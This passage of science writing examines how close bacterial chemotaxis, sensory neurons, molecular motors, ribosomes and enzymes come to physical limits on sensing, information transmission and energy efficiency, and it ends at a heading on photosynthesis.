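Like *E. coli*, the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii* had a reputation for near-perfect sensing. In 2019 Brumley and colleagues fitted simulations to its movements and estimated that its sensing was within a factor of about six of the limit. Their limit applies to a cell that makes a new estimate every 0.1 seconds and forgets the previous one.

According to Mattingly and colleagues, the signal that *V. ordalii* follows lasts about 0.45 seconds, and an ideal cell would average over all of that time. Mora and Wingreen (2010), in *Limits of Sensing Temporal Concentration Changes by Single Cells*, had already extended Berg and Purcell's work from steady concentrations to changing ones, and their limit also depends on the cube of the time. Increasing the time from 0.1 to 0.45 seconds therefore moves the limit by a factor of 4.5³, or about 90, which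 leaves *V. ordalii* short of it by a factor of about 540. Nobody measured the bacterium's internal signals for either estimate, so the revision mainly shows how much the first result depended on the choice of 0.1 seconds.

### Whether the lost information matters

Endres accepts that *E. coli* loses most of the information but doubts that this makes it a poor navigator. After a tumble, every direction is equally likely, and the cell makes progress only by changing how long its runs last. Noise makes some runs too long and others too short. In a shallow gradient these errors average out, so the cell climbs as fast as it would without noise.

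He contrasts this with the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, whose much larger cells appear to compare concentrations across their bodies and then move in the direction that seems best. Noise in that comparison sends the cell the wrong way. Measurements of how directly these cells travel fall on a single curve when plotted against the signal-to-noise ratio, but Endres finds no such curve for *E. coli*. Its climbing speed hardly changes over a wide range of concentrations, although many more molecules reach the cell at higher concentrations.

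Mattingly's model also predicts a steady climbing speed, but for a different reason. If noise inside the cell is much larger than the noise from arriving molecules, reducing the arrival noise makes almost no difference. The steady speed therefore cannot show whether *E. coli* copes well with noise or just has a lot of its own.

The simulated ideal cell, which used every arriving molecule, is harder to reconcile with Endres's view. It swam like *E. coli*, and the ratio of the two climbing speeds was close to the square root of the ratio of their information, as the 2021 theory predicts. *E. coli* would climb at about a third of the ideal speed with 10 per cent of the information, and at about an eighth with 1.4 per cent. Endres's "few-fold" advantage is therefore nearer eightfold in the shallowest gradients. He objects that the comparison relies on the same information theory as the claim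 it supports, and wants independent simulations that include more of the cell's biochemistry.

A calculation in *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation* (Das and ten Wolde, 2026) helps reconcile the two positions. In the paper's simplified model of a cell that compares concentrations over time, the climbing speed depends on how strongly the sensor responds to the gradient and how strongly the motors respond to the sensor. The sensor's noise does not appear in the formula, much as Endres argues. But the formula holds only when the motors respond weakly. As Das and ten Wolde made the motors of a simulated *E. coli* more responsive, its climbing speed rose and then fell.

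In their model of a cell that senses across its body, the best strength of response is lower when the sensor is noisier, because a strong response also amplifies the noise. If the same is true of *E. coli*, a cell with a less noisy sensor could usefully respond more strongly and would climb the gradient faster. It would then be true both that noise hardly slows a cell whose responses are fixed, as Endres argues, and that a better sensor would allow a faster cell, as Mattingly's group argues. This seems the most likely way to reconcile the two claims, although nobody has tested it in living bacteria.

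### Why the cell might fall short

Some of the proposed explanations concern the cell's components. *E. coli* must follow gradients over a very wide range of concentrations, so it turns down its response when the background is high, but its internal noise stays the same. It packs its receptors into a dense patch, probably to amplify the signal above the noise of the motors. Spreading them over the whole surface would be better for counting molecules, so the patch suggests that counting is not the main difficulty. The links between neighbouring CheA molecules may also add noise, and the patch contains receptors for several kinds of chemical, which weakens the response to any one of them.

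Other explanations concern what selection has favoured. A cell that climbs quickly may be worse at staying near the peak. Endres cites work by Celani and Vergassola, who argue that the cell's strategy secures the highest guaranteed intake of attractant whatever the pattern of concentrations, and other work suggesting that noise helps cells explore by producing occasional very long runs. Biologists have also long selected laboratory strains for migrating in groups, which create gradients of 100 per cent per millimetre or steeper, and a cell can follow those without a very accurate sensor.

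Better sensing might also take more resources than its benefits justify. Research summarised by NWO (2015), the Dutch research council, found that a cell's accuracy depends on time, energy and signalling proteins, and is limited by whichever is scarcest. In the best design all three are equally limiting, and *E. coli*'s network fits that pattern. A cell could balance its resources like this and still be far from the physical limit if it used little of each.

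Mattingly and colleagues suggest measuring the information rate in individual cells with the same genes, and in mutants. If even one cell came close to the limit, its parts would evidently be good enough, and the typical cell would have to fall short because a higher rate takes too many resources or interferes with other tasks. If no cell did, a restriction built into the machinery would become more likely, though a high demand for resources could produce the same result.

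Endres proposes measuring climbing speed while varying the gradient, the background concentration and the noise from inside and outside the cell. Changing the noise alone might not settle the dispute, since both sides could expect the speed to stay about the same. A better test would be to give cells both quieter sensors and more responsive motors, then measure whether they climb faster than ordinary *E. coli*.

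## Sensory neurons and efficient coding

Unlike *E. coli*, which gets very little information from its surroundings, eyes take in far more than the nerves behind them can use. *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* (Atick, 1992) cites estimates that the light receptors of the human eye collect more than 5 million bits a second, while people can take in only 40 to 50 bits a second by looking or reading. According to the efficient coding hypothesis, early sensory neurons pass on as much information about natural signals as noise and limited energy allow.

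The idea goes back to a narrower version in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (Barlow, 1961). Barlow suggested that the relays between sense organ and brain remove redundancy, the part of a message that the receiver could have predicted. A morning paper, for example, can leave out that the sun set last night because readers already assume it did.

Suppose two nerve fibres, A and B, enter a relay. In any short interval, there is a 70 per cent chance that neither fires, a 20 per cent chance that both fire, a 9 per cent chance that only A fires and a 1 per cent chance that only B fires. Copying these messages unchanged takes 0.5 impulses per interval on average. If the relay has two output fibres, it can signal "both" with an impulse in one, "A alone" with an impulse in the other, and the rare "B alone" with an impulse in each. The average then falls to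 0.31 impulses, and the relay loses no information.

Barlow deliberately left out noise. He also thought it safer to start by assuming the nervous system is efficient, since researchers could correct that assumption wherever experiments contradicted it. The hypothesis was therefore a guide to what to measure, and the evidence for it came later.

Atick illustrates the two forms of redundancy with written English. The 27 symbols (the letters and a space) could carry 4.8 bits each, but some letters are much more common than others, which reduces this to 4.0 bits. Letters also help predict their neighbours (an H often follows a T, for example), which reduces it further to about 1.4 bits. A neuron can waste capacity in the same ways, by hardly ever using some of its responses or by repeating what its neighbours have already signalled.

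### Matching a fly's neurons to natural contrasts

The large monopolar cells, just behind the light receptors in a fly's eye, respond to contrast, the fractional difference between the light at one point and the average around it (−1 for complete darkness). They signal with a smoothly varying voltage, but its range is limited and noise blurs neighbouring values together, so each cell has only a few distinguishable response levels. If a cell is too sensitive, many different contrasts produce the maximum response, and if it is not sensitive enough, most natural contrasts produce nearly the same middling response.

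In *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, Laughlin (1981) calculated the best compromise. He scanned dry woodland and lakeside vegetation with a detector whose field of view was similar to a fly light receptor's, and recorded how often each contrast occurred.

If noise is small and affects every level equally, the information in a response is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the levels, where p is the share of the time that the cell spends at each. The sum is largest when the cell uses every level equally often. Now let a contrast c produce a response r = g(c), which rises from 0 to a maximum of R. The cell spends as much time in a narrow band of responses, dr, as the scene spends in the band of contrasts, dc, that produces it:

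P(r) dr = P(c) dc.

Using every response equally often means that P(r) = 1/R. The slope of the response curve, dr/dc, must then equal R × P(c), and adding up the slope from the lowest contrast gives

g(c) = R × ∫ P(c′) dc′, taken from −1 to c.

The integral is the cumulative distribution, the share of natural contrasts below c. A contrast higher than 80 per cent of those in nature should therefore produce 80 per cent of the full response, and the cell should be most sensitive to the most common contrasts.

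A hypothetical cell with only four levels shows how much this can help. In the scenes it views, 90 per cent of contrasts are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and 5 per cent are spread evenly on each side of that range.

| Response level | Contrasts covered, equal steps | Share of the time | Contrasts covered, matched steps | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to −0.5 | 5% | −1 to −0.28 | 25% |
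| 2 | −0.5 to 0 | 45% | −0.28 to 0 | 25% |
| 3 | 0 to 0.5 | 45% | 0 to 0.28 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.5 to 1 | 5% | 0.28 to 1 | 25% |

Each response carries 1.47 bits with equal steps and 2 bits with matched steps, which is the maximum for four levels. But the cell with matched steps gives the same response to contrasts of 0.3 and 0.9, while the cell with equal steps gives different ones.

Laughlin then let large monopolar cells adapt to bright light and recorded their responses as he suddenly raised or lowered the brightness. Their average responses closely followed the curve he had calculated from the scenes. This is good evidence because he based the prediction on woods and lakesides, without adjusting it to fit the cells. Plenty of neurons have S-shaped response curves for other reasons, so the important result is that this curve's steepness and position matched the prediction.

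### Responses to a real walk

Laughlin showed flies isolated steps in brightness. *Processing of Natural Time Series of Intensities by the Visual System* (van Hateren, 1997) used a more natural stimulus. A volunteer walked outdoors wearing a headband with a light detector that had a narrow field of view, and a bright LED replayed the recorded light to blowflies. Van Hateren argued that a fly would see similar fluctuations, because its blurrier vision roughly compensates for its faster turns and closer surroundings.

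The responses of the large monopolar cells were distributed in close to a bell curve, with middling responses much more common than extreme ones. This contradicts Laughlin's prediction that the cells use all their responses equally often, but not necessarily the efficient coding hypothesis. A flat distribution carries the most information if the cell's range is fixed, but a bell curve carries the most if the variance of the response is fixed, for example because large voltage swings use more energy. Van Hateren thought that both restrictions probably apply, but not enough was known about the cell to say how much each one matters.

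The choice between a flat distribution of responses and a bell curve makes surprisingly little difference to performance. When noise is small, a bell curve with 99 per cent of its responses inside the allowed range carries only about 0.3 bits less per response than a flat distribution over that range. If the variance is fixed instead, a flat distribution carries about 0.25 bits less than a bell curve. A cell could therefore be close to the best possible under either constraint, so measuring its information rate would hardly help to decide which constraint applies.

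The recordings also showed that a single response curve can't describe these cells. The spread of light levels changed greatly from one minute to the next, but the spread of the cells' responses stayed almost constant, so the cells must have been adjusting their sensitivity. Van Hateren couldn't reproduce their responses with fixed linear filters.

### The retina in bright and dim light

Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so if the retina signalled the brightness of each point separately, most of the information it sent would be redundant. Its output neurons, the ganglion cells, remove some of this redundancy. A typical ganglion cell responds to light in a small patch and subtracts the light in the surrounding ring, so it responds strongly to edges and weakly to uniform areas.

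To calculate how much to subtract, we can treat an image as a sum of striped patterns, each with f pairs of light and dark stripes per degree, where f varies between patterns. In natural images, a pattern's strength falls roughly as 1/f, so broad stripes dominate. Without noise, the retina could remove this regularity by amplifying each pattern in proportion to f, making them all equally strong.

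But the random arrival of photons adds about as much noise to fine patterns as to coarse ones. Amplifying the finest stripes would mainly amplify noise, so the best filter boosts detail up to the point where signal and noise are equal and suppresses anything finer. The variance of the signal is proportional to I²/f², where I is the light level and f is the spatial frequency, and the variance of the photon noise is proportional to I. Their ratio is proportional to I/f², so the cutoff frequency is proportional to √I. If the light becomes a hundred times dimmer, the finest stripes worth boosting become ten times wider, ignoring blur from the eye's lens. In very dim light, the best filter for the retina adds neighbouring signals together instead of subtracting them.

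Recordings from the ganglion cells of cats and monkeys show this change from sharpening to averaging. Atick and his colleague Redlich also compared their predictions with the faintest stripes that people can see at different light levels. Using the same constants at every light level, the predictions fit the measurements reasonably well. They fit single ganglion cells less closely. Atick expected this, because the theory describes the retina's combined output and assumes for simplicity that all its cells are alike.

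Van Hateren's *Spatiotemporal Contrast Sensitivity of Early Vision* (1993) also included flicker and movement. The goal in Atick's calculation is to remove redundancy after filtering out noise, whereas the goal in van Hateren's is to maximise the information that gets through a noisy channel with a limited range. Van Hateren adjusted one constant, the typical speed of images across the eye, to match human vision, though doubling or halving it would move the peak sensitivity by only about 25 per cent. Both calculations predict sharpening in bright light and averaging in dim light. This agreement makes the general account more credible, but it also means that we cannot tell from a good fit which of the two goals selection has favoured.

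### How much one neuron transmits

H1, a motion-sensitive nerve cell in the blowfly, signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes. The spikes are all the same size, so only their timing can carry information. In *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, Strong, Koberle and colleagues measured how much information the timing carries without having to know what the spikes mean.

Researchers showed an immobilised fly a pattern of vertical stripes that moved randomly from side to side. They divided the recording into 3-millisecond bins and measured the variety of the spike patterns at 157 bits a second. To find out how much of this variety was noise, they repeated the same movement many times and measured how much the spike patterns still differed. Subtracting the noise left 78 ± 5 bits a second, or about 1.8 bits per spike. With finer time bins, the rate reached 90 bits a second.

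H1 therefore uses about half of its spike train's capacity to carry information. Some of this information is in combinations of spikes. *Symbols and synergy in a neural code* reports that H1 transmitted 75 bits a second, but would have transmitted only 56 if each spike had carried its information independently. *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation* (2007) adds that H1's efficiency is nearly the same in different flies, and rises when the movement the fly sees is more natural.

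The 50 per cent figure compares H1 with a limit set by the variety of the cell's own spike patterns, so it doesn't show how much of the information in the fly's eye reaches H1. *Neural coding of naturalistic motion stimuli* describes an outdoor experiment that gives a better idea of that. Lewen, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck mounted a fly on a motor in a wooded area and turned it as a fly turns when chasing another, though at half the speed. They repeated the movements at noon, shortly before sunset and shortly after. H1 transmitted more information in brighter light, which suggests that photon noise was the main limit on its accuracy. In *E. coli*, by contrast, most of the noise arises inside the cell.

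Outdoors, H1's response also kept increasing up to speeds of about 1,000 degrees a second, compared with 100 in front of a laboratory screen. The screen was dimmer and covered less of the fly's view, so testing with the screen alone would have underestimated tenfold how fast a turn the neuron can follow.

### Rescaling within seconds

The best response curve depends on which signals are common, and the common signals change when a fly stops cruising and starts a chase. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) describes this sensitivity to context as the key requirement of efficient coding. Brenner, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck (2000) tested whether H1 meets this requirement in *Adaptive Rescaling Maximizes Information Transmission*.

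They showed flies the same random movement twice, with every speed doubled the second time. H1's average rate rose only from 69 to 75 spikes a second, and its spikes followed nearly the same pattern in time, whereas a neuron with a fixed response curve would have responded quite differently. H1's response curve had stretched to about twice the width. With faster fluctuations, the curve rescaled in the same way over typical speeds from 18 to 180 degrees a second.

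The researchers then calculated how much information H1 would have transmitted with a wider or narrower curve, and found that the width the cell actually used transmitted the most. This is a stronger result than a good fit because it compares the cell with specific alternatives. But those alternatives differed only in width, so the experiment shows only that flies have found the best setting for an existing circuit, which is much easier than finding the best circuit.

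Rescaling takes several seconds, and it fails when movements are too fast for the cell to follow. It also makes H1's signal ambiguous, since the same firing rate can mean one speed during a cruise and twice that speed during a chase. Neurons that receive the signal need other information to determine the fly's actual speed.

### The energy price of a bit

None of these measurements include energy use. In 1998 Laughlin, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and John Anderson estimated how much energy the blowfly's retina uses to send information. Sending one bit across a synapse, the junction between two neurons, took about 10,000 molecules of ATP. Sending one bit through a light receptor or a large monopolar cell took between 1 million and 10 million molecules.

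Each ATP molecule supplies nearly thirty times the energy of the Landauer limit, so a bit uses roughly 300,000 times the limit at the synapse and 30 million to 300 million times in a light receptor. The limit applies to erasing a bit, which sending one need not involve, so these ratios only indicate the scale. They are still far too large for that distinction to make the cell energy-efficient. Neurons signal by letting ions flow through channels that open and close at random. They need many channels to average out the randomness, and they use ATP to pump the ions back. A fly's neuron can therefore make excellent use of its response levels while using millions of times more energy per bit than physics requires.

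The energy needed to send each bit also affects which code is best. *Why a Bigger Brain?*, a book chapter by Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, points out that each spike carries less information as a neuron fires faster. If time is divided into 3-millisecond bins, a neuron firing 40 times a second could transmit at most about 178 bits a second, or 4.4 bits per spike. At 4 spikes a second, the maximum would be about 31 bits a second, but 7.8 bits per spike. Faster firing also needs a thicker nerve fibre. Doubling the firing rate doubles the fibre's diameter, which quadruples its volume and energy supply.

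Ten slow neurons could therefore send more information than one fast neuron with the same total number of spikes, although the energy needed to keep ten cells alive might cancel the gain in efficiency. A neuron should fire more slowly to maximise bits per ATP than to maximise bits per second.

### Information the animal can use

All these calculations measure the amount of information regardless of what it is about, so a neuron could reach an efficiency of 50 per cent while transmitting useless bits. Esteves, Fernandes and Köberle (2011), in *How to take turns*, recorded from both of a fly's H1 neurons, one for each direction of turning. They compared responses to a complete pattern of movement with responses to a reduced version that kept only the moments when the direction reversed. The neurons transmitted the same amount of information in both cases, just enough to specify when the reversals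 happened. Details of the movement affected the spikes mainly in the 80 milliseconds after each reversal. Much of H1's high bit rate may therefore serve to signal to the fly's muscles whether to steer left or right, which may be exactly what a fly needs.

Barlow's 1961 paper proposes an alternative that takes usefulness into account, in which some sensory neurons detect "passwords", particular stimuli that call for particular actions. A frog snaps at small moving objects and flees from large ones, and early experiments found no sign that it uses vision to recognise shapes or find its way around. Some cells in its retina respond most strongly to the kind of object it snaps at. These cells would score badly on any measure of information transmitted, because they discard most of the information in the scene, but they may be very useful to the frog.

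Removing redundancy can do harm. Barlow noted that an efficient code tends to subtract the average brightness of a scene, but the reflex that narrows the pupil in bright light depends on it.

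## Enzymes and molecular motors

A fly's neurons use millions of times more energy per bit than physics requires, but some of the molecules inside them waste very little. The best-known example is ATP synthase, which makes most of the ATP in our cells. It is two rotary motors joined by a shaft. Protons flowing across a membrane drive the first motor, Fo, which turns the shaft inside the second, F1. As the shaft turns, F1 assembles ATP from its breakdown products, ADP and phosphate. If researchers detach F1 and give it ATP, it runs in reverse, splitting the ATP and turning the shaft. Biochemists call the detached motor F1-ATPase.

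### How F1-ATPase turns

F1-ATPase is a ring of six proteins with a shaft through the middle. Three of the six have a site that binds and splits ATP, and the three sites are always at different stages. The motor stays still until an ATP molecule enters the empty site. The protein then closes around the ATP and pushes on the shaft, which turns about 80 degrees. The motor pauses while another site finishes splitting its ATP and the products leave, which lets the shaft turn another 40 degrees. The next site is now empty, and the cycle repeats. Each 120-degree step uses one ATP, so a full turn uses three.

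The work done in one step is the torque multiplied by the angle in radians, so the efficiency is

efficiency = (torque × 2π/3) / Δμ,

where Δμ is the energy available from one ATP at the concentrations in the experiment. Noji and Ueno (2022), in *How Does F1-ATPase Generate Torque?*, give a torque of about 40 piconewton-nanometres. That makes about 80 piconewton-nanometres of work per step, or roughly 20 kT, which is nearly all the energy that ATP supplies. This is better evidence than the Neher Lab's calculation from protons, which used the energy of ATP under standard laboratory conditions.

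### Why it is most efficient when it barely moves

A motor that turned all of its fuel's energy into work would have no reason to go forwards rather than backwards. For a motor that always uses one ATP per forward step and remakes one per backward step,

forward steps / backward steps = e^((Δμ − W)/kT),

where W is the work done against the load in each step. The difference, Δμ − W, becomes heat. The table shows what this means for a motor that gets 20 kT from each ATP.

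| Work per step | Heat per step | Forward steps for each backward step | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kT | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 19 kT | 1 kT | 2.7 | 95% |
| 17 kT | 3 kT | 20 | 85% |
| 10 kT | 10 kT | 22,000 | 50% |

At 100 per cent efficiency the motor makes no progress, so it delivers no power. *Single molecule thermodynamics of ATP synthesis by F1-ATPase* (2012) measured an efficiency of nearly 100 per cent at stall, the point where the load halts the average rotation. *Role of directional fidelity in multiple extreme performance of F1-ATPase motor* (2013) reports that the work at stall matched the energy of ATP to within about 0.75 kT, or about 4 per cent, over a wide range of conditions.

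F1-ATPase also wastes little energy when it is moving, but this claim needs a broader definition of efficiency. Toyabe, Okamoto and colleagues (2010), in *Nonequilibrium energetics of a single F1-ATPase molecule*, fixed the motor to glass and attached two tiny plastic beads to its shaft. They applied torque to the beads with a rotating electric field and calculated how much heat the beads gave off as the motor dragged them through water. Part of this heat comes from steady rotation and the rest from jerky movement. To measure the second part, they compared how much the beads' speed fluctuated with how strongly it responded to small pushes. Thermal motion alone produces fluctuations in a fixed proportion to the response, so any excess must come from the motor.

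The work and the heat from dragging the beads totalled about 72 to 78 piconewton-nanometres per step, the energy of one ATP. When the group changed the concentrations so that each ATP supplied about 110, the total rose to match. So the motor passed on almost all the energy it received, though not all of it as useful work. In one test, a torque of 17.7 piconewton-nanometres slowed the shaft from 5.1 turns a second to 2.6. The work against that torque was 37 piconewton-nanometres per step, about half of what the ATP supplied, and dragging the beads used the rest.

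These measurements cover only F1, one half of ATP synthase. According to *Efficiently driving F1 molecular motor in experiment by suppressing nonequilibrium variation* (2025), biophysicists still don't know in detail how Fo applies torque to F1. The complete enzyme could therefore lose energy that experiments on F1 alone would not detect.

### Kinesin

Kinesin is a motor protein that carries cargo around the cell by walking along protein tracks on two "heads". It moves 8 nanometres for each ATP and stops advancing against a force of about 7 piconewtons. Multiplying distance by force gives 56 piconewton-nanometres of work, about two-thirds of the 85 that ATP supplies. But Ariga (2024), in *Nonthermal fluctuations accelerate biomolecular motors*, points out that a stalled kinesin keeps stepping back and forth and using up ATP, so its true efficiency at that point is zero. Kinesin generally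 splits more ATP when it steps backwards, unlike F1-ATPase, which can remake it.

Ariga, Tomishige and Mizuno (2017), in *Nonequilibrium Energetics of Molecular Motor Kinesin*, measured kinesin's energy use as it moved. They attached a bead to a kinesin molecule and pulled back on it with a focused laser at 2 piconewtons, close to the load at which kinesin delivers the most power. Useful work and heat from the bead made up only about 20 per cent of the energy supplied. The other 80 per cent was apparently lost inside the motor. Backward steps were too rare to explain this loss.

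A motor must lose some energy to keep moving forwards, but kinesin loses more than it needs to. The rates that Ariga's group fitted to their data imply about 43 forward steps for every backward one when there is no load. By the formula for a reversible motor, that ratio requires a loss of less than 4 kT per step, but kinesin loses about 16 kT. The extra loss may make kinesin faster, or may serve no purpose.

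Kato, Ariga and Tanogami (2026), in *Energy Conversion, Fluctuation Suppression, and Information Transfer in the Thermodynamic Performance*, used a single model to calculate four kinds of efficiency for kinesin, and concluded that selection doesn't seem to have optimised it for any of them. Its ordinary efficiency peaked at 18 per cent. Its efficiency after allowing for the information that passes between motor and cargo was no more than about 30 per cent in cell-like conditions, compared with an earlier estimate of 70 to 90 per cent.

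Ariga suspects that the experiments put kinesin in the wrong surroundings. A living cell is full of moving machinery that jostles the motor, and kinesin's forward stepping rate depends exponentially on load, so a brief drop in load speeds it up more than an equal increase slows it down. Ariga's group found that adding random forces did make heavily loaded kinesin walk faster, but this doesn't show that it wastes less energy. Ariga also finds it hard to believe that a motor could remain so inefficient after hundreds of millions of years of evolution. That doubt is a reason to look for a hidden advantage, but it can't count as evidence that evolution produces efficient designs, because it already assumes that evolution does so.

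### The energy needed to copy a sequence

Cells also use ATP to put molecules in the right order. A ribosome, the machine that makes proteins, selects one of 20 kinds of amino acid for each position in the chain. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) compares the energy this takes with a generalised form of the Landauer limit. Turning a random sequence into a specified one reduces disorder, which requires at least kT ln 20 of energy per amino acid if all 20 kinds are equally common. For DNA, which has four kinds of base, the minimum is kT ln 4 per base.

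| | Minimum energy per unit | Energy the cell uses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an amino acid to a protein | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules (4 ATP) | 26 |
| Adding a base to DNA | 5.7 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules (12 ATP) | 165 |

The ribosome's energy use is therefore within a factor of about 30 of the minimum. The best supercomputers of the time used more than a million times as much energy to operate on a single bit as a ribosome uses to add an amino acid.

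The ratios depend on what the minimum includes. The simplest calculation leaves out the energy needed to gather molecules that are spread through the cell. Treating every molecule as distinguishable partly accounts for this energy and lowers both ratios to about 16. But the smallest bacteria use more than ten times as much energy per useful amino acid as the largest, because most of their protein synthesis replaces damaged proteins.

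Kempes and colleagues do not credit selection with the ribosome's efficiency, because most chemical processes that could do the same job might use about as much energy. We can't tell whether the figure of 26 is unusually good without knowing how alternative ribosomes would perform.

### Why accuracy takes extra energy

Some of the ribosome's extra energy use prevents mistakes. Amino acids arrive attached to carrier molecules, and the ribosome recognises the right carrier because it binds more tightly than the wrong ones. If the ribosome relied on binding alone, its error rate couldn't be lower than about e^(−Δ/kT), where Δ is the difference in binding energy. A difference of 4.6 kT would give one error in every 100 amino acids. Kempes and colleagues take the average protein to be 325 amino acids long, and at that error rate only about 4 per cent of proteins of that length would be free of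 errors.

In 1974 the physicist John Hopfield proposed a way round this limit, which he called kinetic proofreading. After the carrier binds, the ribosome splits a molecule of GTP, which is similar to ATP, and the carrier has a second chance to fall off before its amino acid joins the chain. If a wrong carrier passes each check 1 per cent as often as a right one, it passes both one ten-thousandth as often. About 97 per cent of proteins would then have no errors.

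The second check works only because the cell supplies energy. Without that energy, carriers could enter by the route rejected ones use to leave, skipping the first check, and the error rate would return to one in 100. Splitting GTP makes that route effectively one-way. The ribosome also rejects some correct carriers at the second check, which wastes the GTP used on them.

As with erasing a bit, a process could reach the minimum energy only by running infinitely slowly, but a bacterial ribosome adds 10 to 20 amino acids a second. A cell therefore couldn't reduce the energy it uses to make proteins by the full factor of 26 without making them more slowly or less accurately.

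### The diffusion ceiling

Two numbers describe how fast an enzyme works. The turnover number, kcat, is the number of reactions that one enzyme molecule completes per second when it has as much substrate (the molecule it acts on) as it can handle. The other, KM, is the concentration of substrate at which it works at half that speed. At a substrate concentration S, each enzyme molecule completes

v = kcat × S / (KM + S)

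reactions per second. When S is far below KM, this is approximately (kcat/KM) × S, so kcat/KM measures how well an enzyme works when substrate is scarce.

Physics limits this ratio because an enzyme can't act on a molecule before it arrives. Suppose that substrate binds at a rate of kon × S. Once bound, it either leaves at a rate koff or reacts at a rate kcat. The chance that it reacts is kcat/(koff + kcat), and therefore

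kcat/KM = kon × kcat/(koff + kcat).

The fraction can't exceed 1, so kcat/KM can't exceed kon, and diffusion limits kon. A sphere of radius a that captures every molecule touching it does so at a rate of 4πDa per unit of concentration, where D is the diffusion coefficient. For a sphere 1 nanometre in radius and a molecule that diffuses like aspartate, this is about 6 × 10⁹ per molar per second. But the substrate has to reach the active site, the small part of the enzyme where the reaction happens. If that is a disc 0.3 nanometres in radius, the rate is 4D times the radius, or about 6 × 10⁸ per molar per second. Biochemists usually put the limit between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰, depending on the size of the target and whether electric charges help attract the substrate.

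The classic example of an enzyme near this limit is triosephosphate isomerase, which converts one three-carbon sugar into another when cells break down glucose. Its kcat/KM is about 2 × 10⁸. In 1976 the chemists John Albery and Jeremy Knowles argued that it was almost perfect, because its slowest step was the arrival of substrate and speeding up the chemistry would hardly help.

### The average enzyme

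Most enzymes are much less efficient than triosephosphate isomerase. In *The Moderately Efficient Enzyme*, Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues (2011) collected published measurements for several thousand enzymes. The median kcat was about 10 per second and the median KM about 100 micromolar. The median kcat/KM was about 10⁵ per molar per second, three orders of magnitude below the lowest usual estimate of the diffusion limit. At that rate, with the 0.3-nanometre active site, only about one arrival in 6,000 would lead to a reaction.

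Fast enzymes are rare. According to BioNumbers' *Median turnover number for the entire data set of enzymes*, about 60 per cent of turnover numbers lie between 1 and 100 per second. If turnover numbers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, only about 1 enzyme in 170 would reach 10,000 per second. Sandwalk (2012), a biochemistry blog, describes a similar survey of nearly 2,000 enzymes in which triosephosphate isomerase and other common textbook examples are far out in the upper tail. Even the enzymes just before and after triosephosphate isomerase in the breakdown of glucose are far from the physical limit.

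Textbooks feature triosephosphate isomerase because it is exceptional, and rod cells and F1-ATPase are famous for similar reasons. Judging evolution by its famous designs would therefore make it seem to get much closer to physical limits than it usually does. Enzymes help correct this bias because biochemists have measured thousands of them on the same scale. Nobody has a comparable survey of sense organs or ways of learning.

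Despite the gap, most enzymes may not be able to become a thousand times better. The diffusion ceiling does not depend on how difficult the reaction is, and some reactions may be too hard for any protein to catalyze that quickly. The constrained limit for a particular reaction could be far lower, but biochemists rarely know what it is. A higher kcat/KM would also make little difference to some enzymes, because they work where substrate is plentiful.

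Differences between groups of enzymes suggest that an enzyme's speed also depends on how useful that speed is to the organism. BioNumbers gives a median kcat of 79 per second for enzymes that process carbohydrates and energy in central metabolism, which handles the cell's largest flows of material. The median is 2.5 per second for secondary metabolism, which makes compounds such as pigments and toxins. This thirtyfold difference fits the idea that selection for speed is weaker where less depends on speed, though the two groups also carry out different chemistry. Some important enzymes are still slow, such as rubisco, which plants use to capture carbon dioxide and which completes only a few reactions a second.

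### Enzymes and machines that people have designed

Researchers can now design enzymes as good as the average natural one, at least for a few reactions. In *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes*, Listov, Vos and colleagues chose a reaction for which no natural enzyme is known to have evolved. They combined fragments of natural proteins on a computer, adjusted the results to make them stable, and added an active site. Of the first 73 designs they tested, three worked, and the best two had kcat/KM values of only 210 and 130. Further changes to the active site raised the first to 3,600 and the second to 12,700.

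They then replaced one amino acid in the better of these enzymes, which made it about ten times better, reaching 123,000. Every earlier design for this reaction had included an amino acid of that kind, and designers had thought it was essential. Previously, researchers had needed repeated rounds of mutation and selection in the laboratory to get enzymes this good.

| Enzyme | kcat (per second) | kcat/KM (per molar per second) |
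|---|---|---|
| Median natural enzyme | 10 | 100,000 |
| Earlier computer designs for the Kemp reaction | 0.006 to 0.7 | 1 to 420 |
| Best design by Listov and colleagues | 30 | 123,000 |
| A retro-aldolase by Braun and colleagues | 0.03 | 290 |

Listov and colleagues regard kcat as a stricter test than kcat/KM, because a design can achieve a high kcat/KM just by binding its substrate tightly, even if it catalyzes the reaction slowly. Their enzyme does well on both measures.

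The retro-aldolase in the table, an enzyme that splits a carbon–carbon bond, comes from *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding* (Braun, Tripp and colleagues, 2025). They used machine learning to build new proteins around an active site that laboratory evolution had already produced, and 32 of the 35 they made worked. The fastest sped up the reaction about five million times, but its turnover number was still nearly 300 times lower than the median for natural enzymes.

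Success with one reaction doesn't carry over easily to others. *Computational design of metalloproteases* (2025) notes that zinc enzymes designed earlier split esters that chemists had made easy to break, whereas the bonds that link amino acids in proteins are much more stable. *Bridging Algorithms and Biocatalysis*, a 2026 review, finds that new designs still tend to be less efficient than natural enzymes, and that design works best for reactions researchers have already studied closely. Even the best Kemp enzyme, which matches a typical natural enzyme in efficiency, is about three orders of magnitude below the diffusion limit.

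F1-ATPase passes on nearly all the energy of each ATP it splits, and no artificial machine of its size comes close to that efficiency. *Autonomous Non‐Equilibrium Self‐Assembly and Molecular Movements Powered by Electrical Energy* describes a system in which an electric current drives molecules to assemble and disassemble. The assembly steps absorbed only about two millionths of the energy supplied. This figure isn't directly comparable with F1-ATPase's efficiency, because it counts all the energy supplied to the solution, and only the molecules near the electrodes were active.

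## Photosynthesis and solar cells

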